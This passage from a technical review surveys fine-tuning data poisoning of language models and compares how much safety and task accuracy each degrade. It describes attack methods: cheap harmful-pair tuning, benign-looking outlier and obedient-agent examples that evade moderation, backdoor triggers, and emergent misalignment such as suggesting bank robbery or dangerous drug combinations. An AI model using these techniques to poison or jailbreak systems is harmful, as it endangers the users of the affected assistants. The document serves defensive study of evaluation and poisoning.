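Safety falls much further than task accuracy at every poison rate. Some of the accuracy loss is probably due to having fewer mathematics problems rather than to the poison itself. The total stayed at 1,000 examples, so the model at the bottom of the table was trained on only half as many problems as the control. A control with 500 problems would separate the two causes.

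Whether safety or accuracy suffers more sometimes depends on which score is treated as the worst case. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a classifier to identify six kinds of vehicle from traffic noise. Its accuracy was 87.6% with clean labels and 86.4% under the heaviest poisoning. If the worst case is picking one of the six at random, the classifier lost 1.7% of what it could lose. But 84.4% of the recordings are of cars, so a program that always answered "car" would score 84.4%. Measured against that score, the classifier lost 1.2 of 3.2 points, or 38%. If safety had fallen by 10%, the safety loss would be larger than the accuracy loss under the first measure but smaller under the second. The second measure seems better when one answer is so common, because always giving that answer takes no skill.

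Using ratios can also reverse the result. Suppose harmful responses rise from 1% to 5% and four-way accuracy falls from 82% to 76%. Accuracy fell further on the common scale, by 10.5% against 4%, but harmful responses became five times as frequent while wrong answers increased by only a third. Both calculations are correct. The share of possible loss shows how much of a behaviour has been lost, and the ratio is closer to what someone counting incidents would notice, but neither measures how bad an incident is. An attacker who flips labels consistently can also push accuracy below guessing, which makes the accuracy loss exceed 100% unless the developer takes zero accuracy as the worst case. It is best to choose the scale before looking at the results and to report the raw percentages alongside it.

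### Damage to a rare class

Overall accuracy can also hide a complete failure. Divide the test set into classes, where class *k* makes up a share β_k of the items and the model gets a share a_k of them right. Overall accuracy is the weighted sum

$$A = \sum_k \beta_k\, a_k$$

If poison changes the model's accuracy on class *j* alone, from a_j to a′_j, every other term cancels and the loss is

$$A - A' = \beta_j\,(a_j - a'_j) \le \beta_j$$

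because accuracy on a class can't fall by more than 100 points. Ruining a class that makes up 3% of the test set costs at most three points overall.

In Dahme's attack on the traffic classifier, overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% even though the poisoned classifier labelled 95.7% of the test trucks as cars. Dahme had relabelled 48 trucks as cars, half a percent of the data. Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings, so overall accuracy should have dropped by about 2.6 points if the clean classifier had recognised every truck. Either the clean classifier was already poor at recognising trucks, or small gains on other classes made up the difference.

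The bound holds for any model and any attack, as Dahme says, but only for the one class's contribution to the lost accuracy. Poison that also damages other classes can lower accuracy further. The bound also depends on the class's share of the test set, which the developer can choose. With equal numbers of all six vehicles, failing on trucks could have lowered accuracy by up to 17 points. Reporting accuracy for each class would also reveal the loss.

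The same arithmetic applies to refusals. If poisoned data made a model answer every request in one of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories and left the others unchanged, the overall harmful-response rate would rise by at most 2.3 points. The retailer cares much more about requests about poisons than about most other categories, so it should look at the worst category as well as the average (chance-constrained training, discussed under limiting the damage, also uses a worst-case measure). But SORRY-Bench has only ten requests per category, so the rate for any single category is imprecise.

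### Ten prompts or two hundred

If a model's true harmful-response rate is *h* and the test consists of *n* independent prompts, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}}$$

About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the truth, though this approximation is rough for very small tests. For a true rate of 10%:

| | 10 prompts | 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
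| Standard error of the rate | 9.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Standard error of the difference between two such models | 13.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Highest true rate consistent with no harmful answers at all (95% confidence) | 26% | 1.5% |

A clean result on ten prompts therefore gives almost no reassurance. Ten prompts can still reveal very large damage, and would probably reveal the jump from 4% to 60% in the invented example above. With 200 prompts and 1,000 accuracy questions, the safety loss is 58%, give or take 8, and the accuracy loss is 3.5%, give or take 6. The retailer could then be sure that safety had fallen further than accuracy, even without knowing whether accuracy had fallen at all.

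Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantom Gains* how easily a small test produces a false alarm. They studied Qwen3-8B models trained on their own answers. In a test with ten prompts, the refusal rate fell by ten points, but with fifty prompts the effect disappeared. They then ran the fifty-prompt test three times on the same saved models. For one training method, the measured changes in the refusal rate were −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The second result was statistically significant (95% interval −19.6 to −3.4), so anyone who had done only that run could have published it as a safety finding.

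The right-hand column of the table doesn't apply to those runs, although each collected 200 answers, because there were four answers to each prompt. Answers to the same prompt tend to agree, so they carry less information than answers to different prompts. Xu and colleagues found that this multiplied the variance by between 1.8 and 2.8, making 200 answers worth about 70 to 110 independent ones. The smallest change they could reliably detect was about eleven points, so they claim only that any real change was smaller than that. It could have been zero or large enough to be worrying. Adding more prompts would help much more than collecting more answers to the same ones.

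Kaplan's test of 35 harmful requests had an 80% chance of detecting a shift only if the shift was at least 11 to 23 points, depending on the models compared. That threshold is about 2.8 standard errors. Halving it takes four times as many requests. Giving both models the same requests and comparing their responses one by one also helps, because hard requests then affect both scores alike.

### Same data, different score

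Testing with more prompts can't remove the randomness in training. Fraser and colleagues tuned two small models on two popular harmless datasets, five times each, changing only the random seed, which fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes through the data answered 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Chance in sampling 440 answers would typically produce a spread of less than five points across five runs, so the seed probably accounts for much of that gap. Cao and colleagues, who used three seeds for each combination of model and dataset, found a median spread of 5 points and a maximum of 26.

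Luck in training affects the control as much as the poisoned model. If it gives each model's score a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between one poisoned run and one control run has a standard error of about 7 points, however many prompts the developer uses. Averaging five runs of each reduces that to about 3 points. Repeating runs is expensive for a large model, but without some repetition the developer can't tell a moderately harmful batch of data from an unlucky seed.

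The training settings a developer chooses can matter even more. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that one pass through the harmless Alpaca dataset raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's share of highly harmful answers from 0.3% to between 15.8% and 46.4%, depending only on the learning rate and the number of examples processed per step. The effect of longer training isn't consistent. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share fell from 31.8% after one pass to 23.0% after five, while Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness in open models stayed level or rose with further passes. A developer therefore learns very little about the poison by comparing a poisoned model with a control tuned at different settings.

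The score also depends on how the developer runs the test. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, made their tuned Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on their Mistral models. Larsen tested four ordinary assistants on 876 harmful prompts, each under twenty combinations of temperature and seed, and between 18% and 28% of the prompts received different verdicts under different combinations. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, the verdicts changed for 5% to 12% of prompts, partly because of the judge. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B, which succeeded 71% to 85% of the time under several reasonable set-ups with a system prompt and 47% of the time without one.

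For models that can reason before answering, the reasoning setting may matter most. Kaplan tested a Qwen model tuned on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. A judge scored the model's responses to harmful requests from 1 to 7. With reasoning on, its average score was the same as the control's. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 1.43 points lower than the control. A developer who tests with reasoning on and later switches it off to save money has not tested the model in the setting it is released with.

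## What harmful answers do to safety and to task accuracy

The simplest kind of poisoned data pairs a harmful request with an answer that complies. In 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* showed that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten such pairs, repeated five times, raised the share of 330 test requests that got the most harmful grade of answer from 1.8% to 88.8%. The training used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and cost under 20 cents. In Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten pairs and only five weight updates raised the same rate from 0.3% to 50%, and fifty pairs raised it to 80%.

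Those training sets contained only harmful pairs, so there was no task accuracy to measure. Later experiments mix a few bad examples into many good ones, as in the data someone would use to tune a real product.

### Safety and accuracy in the same runs

In the runs described earlier, Ham and colleagues raised the poison rate while keeping the training set at 1,000 examples. In another series, with the same model and mathematics task, they kept the rate at 10% and enlarged the set. They also repeated each run after a guard model had removed the examples it judged harmful, which approximates a clean-tuned control. All results are percentages.

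| Training examples | Of which harmful | Harmful-response rate | Task accuracy | Harmful-response rate, filtered data | Task accuracy, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 16.2 | 39.9 | 3.4 | 42.5 |
| 1,500 | 150 | 38.7 | 43.5 | 1.8 | 43.6 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 55.7 | 46.8 | 2.4 | 45.9 |
| 2,500 | 250 | 63.2 | 46.4 | 4.4 | 44.4 |

With the largest set, the poisoned model had lost more than 60% of the safety it could lose, measured against the filtered run, but was two points better at mathematics. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen that collecting more data helped with mathematics and missed the loss of safety.

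A larger set also means more training steps, but steps alone can't explain the rise, because the filtered runs had nearly as many and stayed below 5%. The series doesn't show whether 250 different harmful examples would have a different effect from 100 examples repeated two and a half times.

Filtering also shows that the shortage of mathematics problems, rather than the poison, caused most or all of the four-point loss of accuracy in the earlier series. With the harmful examples filtered out and half of the problems missing, accuracy still fell from 43.7% to 38.1%.

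More safety training beforehand helped mainly against light poisoning. When Ham and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 safety examples before fine-tuning, a 10% poison rate led it to answer 48.1% of requests harmfully. With 10,000 safety examples, that fell to 16.2%. At a 50% poison rate, more safety training reduced harmful answers only from 79.8% to 71.3%, and the model that received it was worse at mathematics.

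Other model families show the same imbalance, though its size varies. With 100 harmful examples in 1,000, Gemma2-9B answered 26.1% of harmful requests, against 1.3% after filtering, and Qwen2-7B answered 11.3% against 1.7%. Accuracy changed by less than a point in both. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, found much higher rates after mixing harmful pairs into 1,000 examples of film-review classification and training for twenty passes:

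| Model | Harmful-response rate at 5% poison | 10% | 20% | 30% | Task accuracy across the four rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 | 74.3 | 93.8 to 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.5 | 68.7 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 95.1 to 95.6 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 58.1 | 71.2 | 70.3 | 70.6 | 93.6 to 94.5 |

Fifty harmful examples did most of the damage, and using six times as many added little. The table includes no run without harmful examples, so it doesn't show how much of the harm the film reviews caused alone. A further experiment suggests that they caused little of it. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on fifty harmful requests with a trigger, paired with harmful answers, and fifty without the trigger, paired with refusals. The tuned model answered 65.7% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 3.2% when it wasn't. General damage to the weights would have raised both figures,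 although the fifty refusals may have repaired some of it.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) found the same pattern in more recent models. With training sets that were half harmful, Qwen-3.5-4B's harmful-response rate rose from 35% to 64% while its mathematics accuracy rose from 17% to 63%. Lighter poisoning had a smaller effect on safety. On film reviews, the harmful-response rate was 42.5% with 5% poison and 54.6% with 50%, while accuracy stayed above 97%.

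The absolute harm scores in that study need caution. Its untuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 55% for harm, whereas Cao and colleagues had measured 0.7% for the same model with other prompts and judges. Further safety training by Entesari and Fazlyab unexpectedly raised the score to 79%, which left little room for the poisoned data to increase it. They took their harmful requests from the BeaverTails collection and judged the answers with its moderation model. Ham and colleagues and Lu and colleagues did the same, so the three studies are less independent than they look. Differences within each study are more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

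It isn't clear which tasks leave a model most vulnerable to poisoned data. With 10% poison, Ham and colleagues measured a harmful-response rate of about 42% when the honest data was film reviews and about 20% when it was mathematics. In Lu and colleagues' runs, mathematics left the model slightly less safe than film reviews did.

### A few tokens deep

According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), a handful of examples can undo safety training that used thousands because that training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat starts its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. If those opening words are the main reason it behaves safely, then a model with no safety training should also behave safely when its answers are made to start with them.

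The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma-7B base model, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary writing that text that opens with an apology usually goes on to decline.

Qi and colleagues then compared the safety-trained models with their base versions one token at a time. They took harmful requests *x* with harmful answers *y* and computed, at each position *k* in the answer,

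$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

which measures how differently the two models predict the next token once the harmful answer has got that far. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. So safety training had made a harmful answer unlikely to start, and had done little to stop one that was under way. When Qi and colleagues supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer themselves, the safety-trained models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time, up from nearly never.

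A hypothetical example shows why this makes safety easy to lose. Suppose a model begins a compliant answer to 1% of harmful requests and completes 60% of the answers it begins. Its harmful-response rate is 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.6%. If fine-tuning raises the first probability to 90% and leaves the second unchanged, the rate rises to 54%, and the attacker doesn't have to teach the model anything about the subject of the request.

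Supervised training is also well suited to making that change, because the least probable tokens have the largest effect on the weight updates, and in a harmful answer those are the opening words. When Qi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful pairs, the loss, the gradients and the drift from the original model were all largest at the first few tokens. Attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

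They attribute the shallowness to how developers teach refusal. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never begins a harmful answer, so it gets no practice at stopping partway through one.

If this were the whole explanation, preventing the first tokens' probabilities from changing during tuning would preserve safety. Lu and colleagues tested a defence that keeps those probabilities close to the safety-trained model's. For Llama-3.1-8B at a 10% poison rate, it reduced the harmful-response rate from 67.8% to 25.9%. Drift at the start of the answer therefore seems to account for a large part of the damage. The rest could come from changes later in the answer, or from early drift that the defence discourages but doesn't prevent. With the defence in place, the harmful-response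 rate rose from 21.5% at 5% poison to 33.3% at 30%.

### Why the task survives

The token-by-token evidence explains how safety breaks, but not why accuracy holds up in the same run. Accuracy probably holds up because the attacker isn't trying to damage it. A harmful pair contradicts the model's habit of refusing, but not what it has learned about arithmetic.

*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of content. It compares Llama-2-7B-Chat tuned on 100 openly harmful pairs with the same model tuned on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a harmless set of general instructions. Harmfulness is the judge's average score from 1 to 5, and utility is the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness.

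| Training data | Harmfulness | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 5.40 |
| 100 random harmless examples | 1.13 | 3.61 |
| 100 harmful examples | 3.55 | 3.62 |

The harmful content accounts for all of the safety loss but none of the loss of general ability, since tuning on a hundred examples of any kind reduced it by about the same amount. Models tuned on harmful data therefore still lose general ability, and those trained on mixed sets have good accuracy figures partly because the sets also contain examples of the task.

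That is a different explanation, in which the honest examples protect the skill they teach. Two of Ham and colleagues' runs allow a rough test. The first, with 300 harmful examples and 700 mathematics problems, produced 39.1% mathematics accuracy and a harmful-response rate of 57.3%. The second, with 250 harmful examples and 2,250 mathematics problems, produced 46.4% and 63.2%. Tripling the honest examples improved mathematics but brought no visible improvement in safety, even with slightly fewer harmful examples. The second run was also longer, which may have given its harmful examples more effect. Still, the result fits Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data dilutes poison very little, and it would be expected if mathematics problems give the model practice at mathematics but not at refusing.

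Safety may also be more fragile than other abilities. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a model's weights. As they increased the noise, refusals failed first, and at one level safety had disappeared while utility was declining only slowly. The experiment involved no attacker and no training data, so neither an attacker targeting safety nor honest examples protecting task accuracy can explain the imbalance here.

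Fragility doesn't fully explain the loss of safety, because harmful examples don't need to move the weights far. Lu and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples with a penalty for moving away from the original weights. Between step 60 and step 600, the model's distance from those weights stayed at about 0.9, while its harmful-response rate climbed from 8% to 73%. Ordinary training on film reviews moved the weights more than twice as far. They also ran training eight times restricted to narrow random directions in the space of possible weights, and the harmful-response rate passed 65% every time. Evidently, many different small changes to the weights can make a model harmful. Training on harmful examples produces one of these changes, while random noise has to be large to have the same effect.

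### Damage from harmless data

The harmless examples in a training set can weaken refusals too, as the clean-tuned controls showed. In the 2023 experiments, one pass through Dolly, another harmless instruction set, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of highly harmful answers from 4.5% to 23.9% and Llama-2-7b-Chat's from 0.6% to 12.1%. These increases are much smaller than those from ten harmful pairs, but still too large to ignore.

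Harmless datasets differ in how much they weaken a model's safety. Kim and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 16% of harmful requests after training on Dolly and with none after training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a set of answers with detailed explanations. With 50,000 ORCA examples, the rate was 0.19%. The model also scored better for utility after ORCA than after Dolly. ORCA was slightly more similar to a collection of safety examples than the other sets were, but all the similarities were so low that Kim and colleagues doubt this explains much.

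The differences within a dataset can be as large as those between datasets. Guan and colleagues searched Alpaca and Dolly for outliers, meaning harmless examples that would change the model's weights unusually strongly. Tuning on 100 of them gave harmfulness scores of 3.47 and 3.71, about the same as the 3.55 from openly harmful pairs. Tuning on all of Alpaca gave 1.38. An attacker could therefore cause about as much damage with harmless examples as with harmful ones, and a careless developer could collect some of the same harmless examples by chance.

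Over 90% of their first selection consisted of very short answers. Training on random examples with answers of fewer than four tokens also made the model more harmful, though it then tended to reply in a word or two, which limits how useful its replies could be. This fits the idea of shallow safety training, since answers that short consist only of opening tokens. But the scores of 3.47 and 3.71 come from a selection that corrected for length, so short answers can't be the only cause.

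*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* had already tested ten purpose-written examples that looked harmless. They taught the model to identify as a totally obedient agent and to begin its answers by agreeing. After ten passes over these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave highly harmful answers to 87.3% of test requests, up from none. None of the moderation tools in the study flagged any of the examples. Here too, the training changed how the model begins its answers, and the model already had the harmful knowledge before fine-tuning.

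Two studies examine the model's internals to find the cause of accidental damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked the weights during tuning on harmless data and found that they drifted steadily towards directions associated with harmful answers. Some examples contributed much more to the drift than others, which is consistent with the results on outliers.

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, propose that models use some of the same components to refuse requests and to recall facts. They studied attention heads, the components with which a model draws on earlier words in a text, and found that some heads active in refusals also carry information about false answers. When they pushed Llama-3-8B-Instruct hard towards truthfulness, its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, but attack success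 on harmful requests rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. A gentler push raised accuracy by about one point and lowered safety by about one point. Disabling twenty of the shared heads also weakened refusals. Tuning a model on honest facts might disturb the same heads, but this can't be inevitable, since Ham and colleagues' filtered mathematics data left the harmful-response rate below 5%.

### How much the training settings explain

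Kim and colleagues argue that much of the damage blamed on harmless data comes from poorly chosen training settings. They changed only the settings, tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same data with smaller learning rates, larger batches and more examples averaged into each update, and training for longer to offset the slower learning. On Dolly, the best settings reduced the harmful-response rate from 16.0% to 4.6% and raised utility from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, the rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, with a small loss of utility.

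The same approach worked on the ten obedient-agent examples, where the rate fell from 45.8% to zero. In other models the rate remained higher, falling from 63% to 13% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49% to 18% for Phi-3. The approach also helped less with disguised requests meant to trick a model. The tuned Llama still complied with 49% of those, compared with 58% under the ordinary settings, and it handled harmless requests in a similar style less well than before. Most of the main figures come from searching answers for stock refusal phrases, a method with weaknesses described earlier, though grading by GPT-4o showed changes in the same direction.

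Adjusting the training settings has not always solved the problem. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes models that became easier to trick after training on another model's responses, which was meant to protect them. Learning rates across a twentyfold range and one to five passes through the data never produced a net gain in safety. Kim and colleagues only reduced a loss, which is an easier standard to meet. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect some loss. If a developer protects safety by keeping the weights near their starting point, the amount of new capability given up depends on how sensitive the model is to small changes around that point. Good settings could still achieve a better trade-off than bad ones.

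There is little direct evidence on whether gentle training would protect a model from openly harmful answers. Kim and colleagues didn't include such answers in their data, and researchers usually run each experiment once with one group of settings, as Fraser and colleagues point out. Settings do matter for defended models: *AsFT* (2025) reports that two existing defences kept harmful scores low only within a narrow range of learning rates.

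The limited evidence suggests that gentle training settings won't be enough to protect safety. The 2023 study found that the number of passes made little difference to an attack with 100 harmful pairs. Lu and colleagues used the lowest learning rate that Kim and colleagues had tried on Llama-2-7B, and they trained a small add-on instead of the weights themselves, which Kim and colleagues had also found to be protective. Fifty harmful examples still produced a harmful-response rate of 68%. The comparison is loose, because the models differed, Lu and colleagues trained for twenty passes, which is a lot, and a given learning rate has a weaker effect on an add-on than on the full weights. A proper test would train on the same harmful examples at several settings and compare each result with a model tuned on clean data at the same settings.

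## What wrong answers, flipped preferences and false rewards do

Harmful answers to harmful requests are easy to recognise. But an attacker can also supply wrong tax advice, swap the two answers in a preference pair, or arrange an undeserved high reward for a response, and the training text may contain nothing that looks dangerous. Some of these attacks reduce task accuracy more than safety.

### Wrong answers

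Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on questions and answers about coding, finance, health or law. Each training set had 6,000 examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% had wrong answers. The errors were obvious in some sets and subtle in others, but the coding sets had only obvious ones. A finance model trained mostly on obvious errors told a college student to put everything into high-risk stocks and use credit cards for emergencies. Another, trained mostly on subtle errors, called municipal bonds essentially risk-free.

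A language model graded each tuned model's answers to new questions in its field, from excellent down to dangerous, and also checked its answers to unrelated questions for harm. In the table, "bad" answers are those graded poor or dangerous, the two lowest grades. All figures are percentages.

| Training errors | Bad task answers, 90% wrong data | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% | Harmful answers to unrelated questions, 90% wrong data | 75% |
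|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, obvious | 49 | 29 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Finance, obvious | 85 | 58 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 22.5 | 9.5 |
| Finance, subtle | 67 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38.9 | 5.0 |
| Health, obvious | 77 | 56 | 9 | 0 | 0 | not known | not known |
| Health, subtle | 84 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not known | not known |
| Law, obvious | 90 | 41 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 29.7 | 2.3 |
| Law, subtle | 85 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46.5 | 0 |

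When half the data or less was wrong, no model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, but models trained on obvious errors already answered 8% to 10% of task questions badly. When 75% of the data was wrong, the finance model trained on obvious errors answered 58% of its task questions badly and 9.5% of unrelated questions harmfully. Task accuracy therefore fell earlier and further than safety, the reverse of what happens with openly harmful examples.

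There were few unrelated questions, and a rate of 2.3% is probably one answer out of 44. The table omits the health results for these questions because they are identical to the finance results, evidently by mistake. The subtle-error models for finance and health also answered only about 50 task questions each, half as many as the other models.

The study's abstract says that 10% to 25% wrong data dramatically degrades task performance, while its results section calls the effect of the same amounts insignificant. The grades support the results section on bad answers, which never exceeded 5% at those levels, and untuned GPT-4o already gave 4% in coding. But the share of excellent answers collapsed, falling in finance from 92% for the untuned model to 16% with 10% wrong data. It was still 17% with half the data wrong, so the wrong answers probably didn't cause the fall. Fine-tuning on any answers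 written in that style might have done the same. A model tuned on entirely correct answers would settle this, but the point Ouyang and colleagues plot as "100% correct" is GPT-4o without any tuning.

The distinction between accuracy and safety is also a little artificial here. In fields like finance and health, a wrong answer can itself be unsafe, even when the request is harmless and the model has no reason to refuse it. Of the 84 bad answers from the finance model at the highest error rate, the judge graded 72 as dangerous. A health model trained on subtle errors told someone with a drooping eyelid to wait instead of seeing a doctor.

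The study also did not test refusals. Kaplan's medical models, described earlier, suggest that wrong answers can weaken refusals somewhat, even when the training data contains no harmful requests.

### Emergent misalignment

The harmful answers to unrelated questions are a case of emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow wrong or harmful answers. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines the effect more strictly. Both the question and the harmful content of the answer must lie outside the subject of the training data, and the model's behaviour must really have changed. A model fine-tuned on finance data that gives bad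 investment tips in a conversation about holidays doesn't meet this definition, because the harmful content is still about finance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with wrong answers in eight other subjects, including law, mathematics and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models tuned on correct answers in the same subjects showed no such change. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and this was also true in the finance and law models trained on 90% wrong data.

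Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the characters that a model learns to imitate from ordinary text, some of whom are unpleasant. Training on bad advice has to make bad advice more probable, and an easy way to do that is to strengthen a character who would give it, which also strengthens that character's other habits. To test this, they compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activity into many features. One feature, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active in every misaligned model. Raising it artificially made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it made the misaligned models behave better. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour.

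If this is right, emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals that harmful examples cause. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned after fine-tuning on wrong advice as the ordinary version did, so the effect can't depend on eroding trained refusals. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more (r = −0.60), which they take as a sign of erosion. But they acknowledge that those models may simply be more sensitive to fine-tuning. Models with higher initial scores also have more room to drop.

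### How much wrong data it takes

The share of wrong answers needed to produce misalignment varies. When Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers in sets of 6,000, mild misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% for insecure code. Ouyang and colleagues found no misalignment with 50% wrong answers in finance and law, but some with 75%. The unpleasant-character feature was already clearly more active with 5% wrong data, when the ordinary test still showed no misalignment.

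The threshold also depends on the test prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then added an instruction to the same questions to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data. The rate rose to 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%. Some misalignment remained when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

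In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The tuned model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. It scored as well as the untuned model on a test of truthfulness. The subject of the bad examples became a trigger even though nobody had chosen a trigger word, presumably because the good examples taught the model to behave well on other subjects. A developer who tests only general questions can therefore conclude that the data has too few bad examples to cause misalignment, when the model is misaligned only on certain subjects.

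Models differ in susceptibility as well. Schreiber and Goldstein tuned twelve open models on insecure code and compared each with a control tuned on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three others did so with one seed. Smaller models are still vulnerable, because bad advice seems to be more potent than bad code. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters showed 40% misalignment while remaining almost entirely coherent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% for models tuned on medical data, 34.5% for financial data and 27.3% for sports data.

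Schreiber and Goldstein also tested copies of the models saved during training. On average, a model had learned 93% of the insecure coding before its answers to other questions became measurably worse than the control's, with a range of 75% to 100% across seven runs. They see this as good news because a developer can stop training early and keep most of the task performance. But the task here was writing insecure code, so for someone with poisoned data, the result means that the model's coding went wrong well before its other answers did. As the share of wrong data grew, Ouyang and colleagues' models deteriorated in the same order.

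All of these thresholds are based on counting wrong examples equally. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traced misalignment to individual training examples and found that dividing them into benign and malign was too simple. The percentage of wrong examples is still a rough guide. The uploader who supplied 70% of the garden retailer's answers could probably make the assistant broadly misaligned with bad gardening advice alone. A reseller who supplied 1.25% probably couldn't, except perhaps on questions that resemble its own help pages.

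### Wrong medical advice and intact benchmarks

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tuned eight models on wrong answers to questions about real patients' notes. The answers discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations or ordered unnecessary scans. GPT-4o recommended a vaccine in 99.5% of cases after tuning on correct answers and in 20.4% after tuning on wrong ones. It recommended dangerous drug combinations in 60.2% of cases, up from 0.5%, and Llama-3.3-70B did so in 94.5%, up from 5.5%.

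They then gave the GPT-4o versions three standard tests of medical knowledge. Each cell shows the percent accuracy of the clean-tuned control, followed by that of the model tuned only on wrong answers.

| Subject of the training data | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 81.9 → 78.9 | 73.6 → 69.9 | 64.3 → 62.3 |
| Drugs | 80.8 → 80.2 | 73.1 → 71.7 | 67.7 → 61.2 |
| Scans | 80.2 → 81.5 | 72.4 → 72.7 | 61.6 → 64.3 |

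Yang and colleagues describe the scores as at the same level. This is slightly generous, since the falls of 3.7 points on MedMCQA and 6.5 on PubMedQA are both more than three standard errors. But a developer would hardly notice them, because the lowest PubMedQA score from a poisoned model is 61.2% and one of the clean models scored 61.6%.

Whether safety fell further than task accuracy here depends on what the task is. The model kept most of its general medical knowledge, but its advice became dangerous. A developer who tuned it to advise on drugs would therefore have lost both task accuracy and safety, and the benchmarks would not have shown either loss. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 1,100 high-risk medical questions, also concludes that medical ability does not predict medical safety. Some medical fine-tuning even made harmful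 answers more specific.

In these experiments, bad recommendations became more frequent as the share of wrong answers grew, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only when that share reached about 75%. Backdoors, by contrast, needed a nearly constant number of poisoned examples regardless of the amount of clean data. A likely reason is that correct advice on the same kind of question counteracts wrong advice that has no trigger, whereas a trigger occurs only in the poisoned examples.

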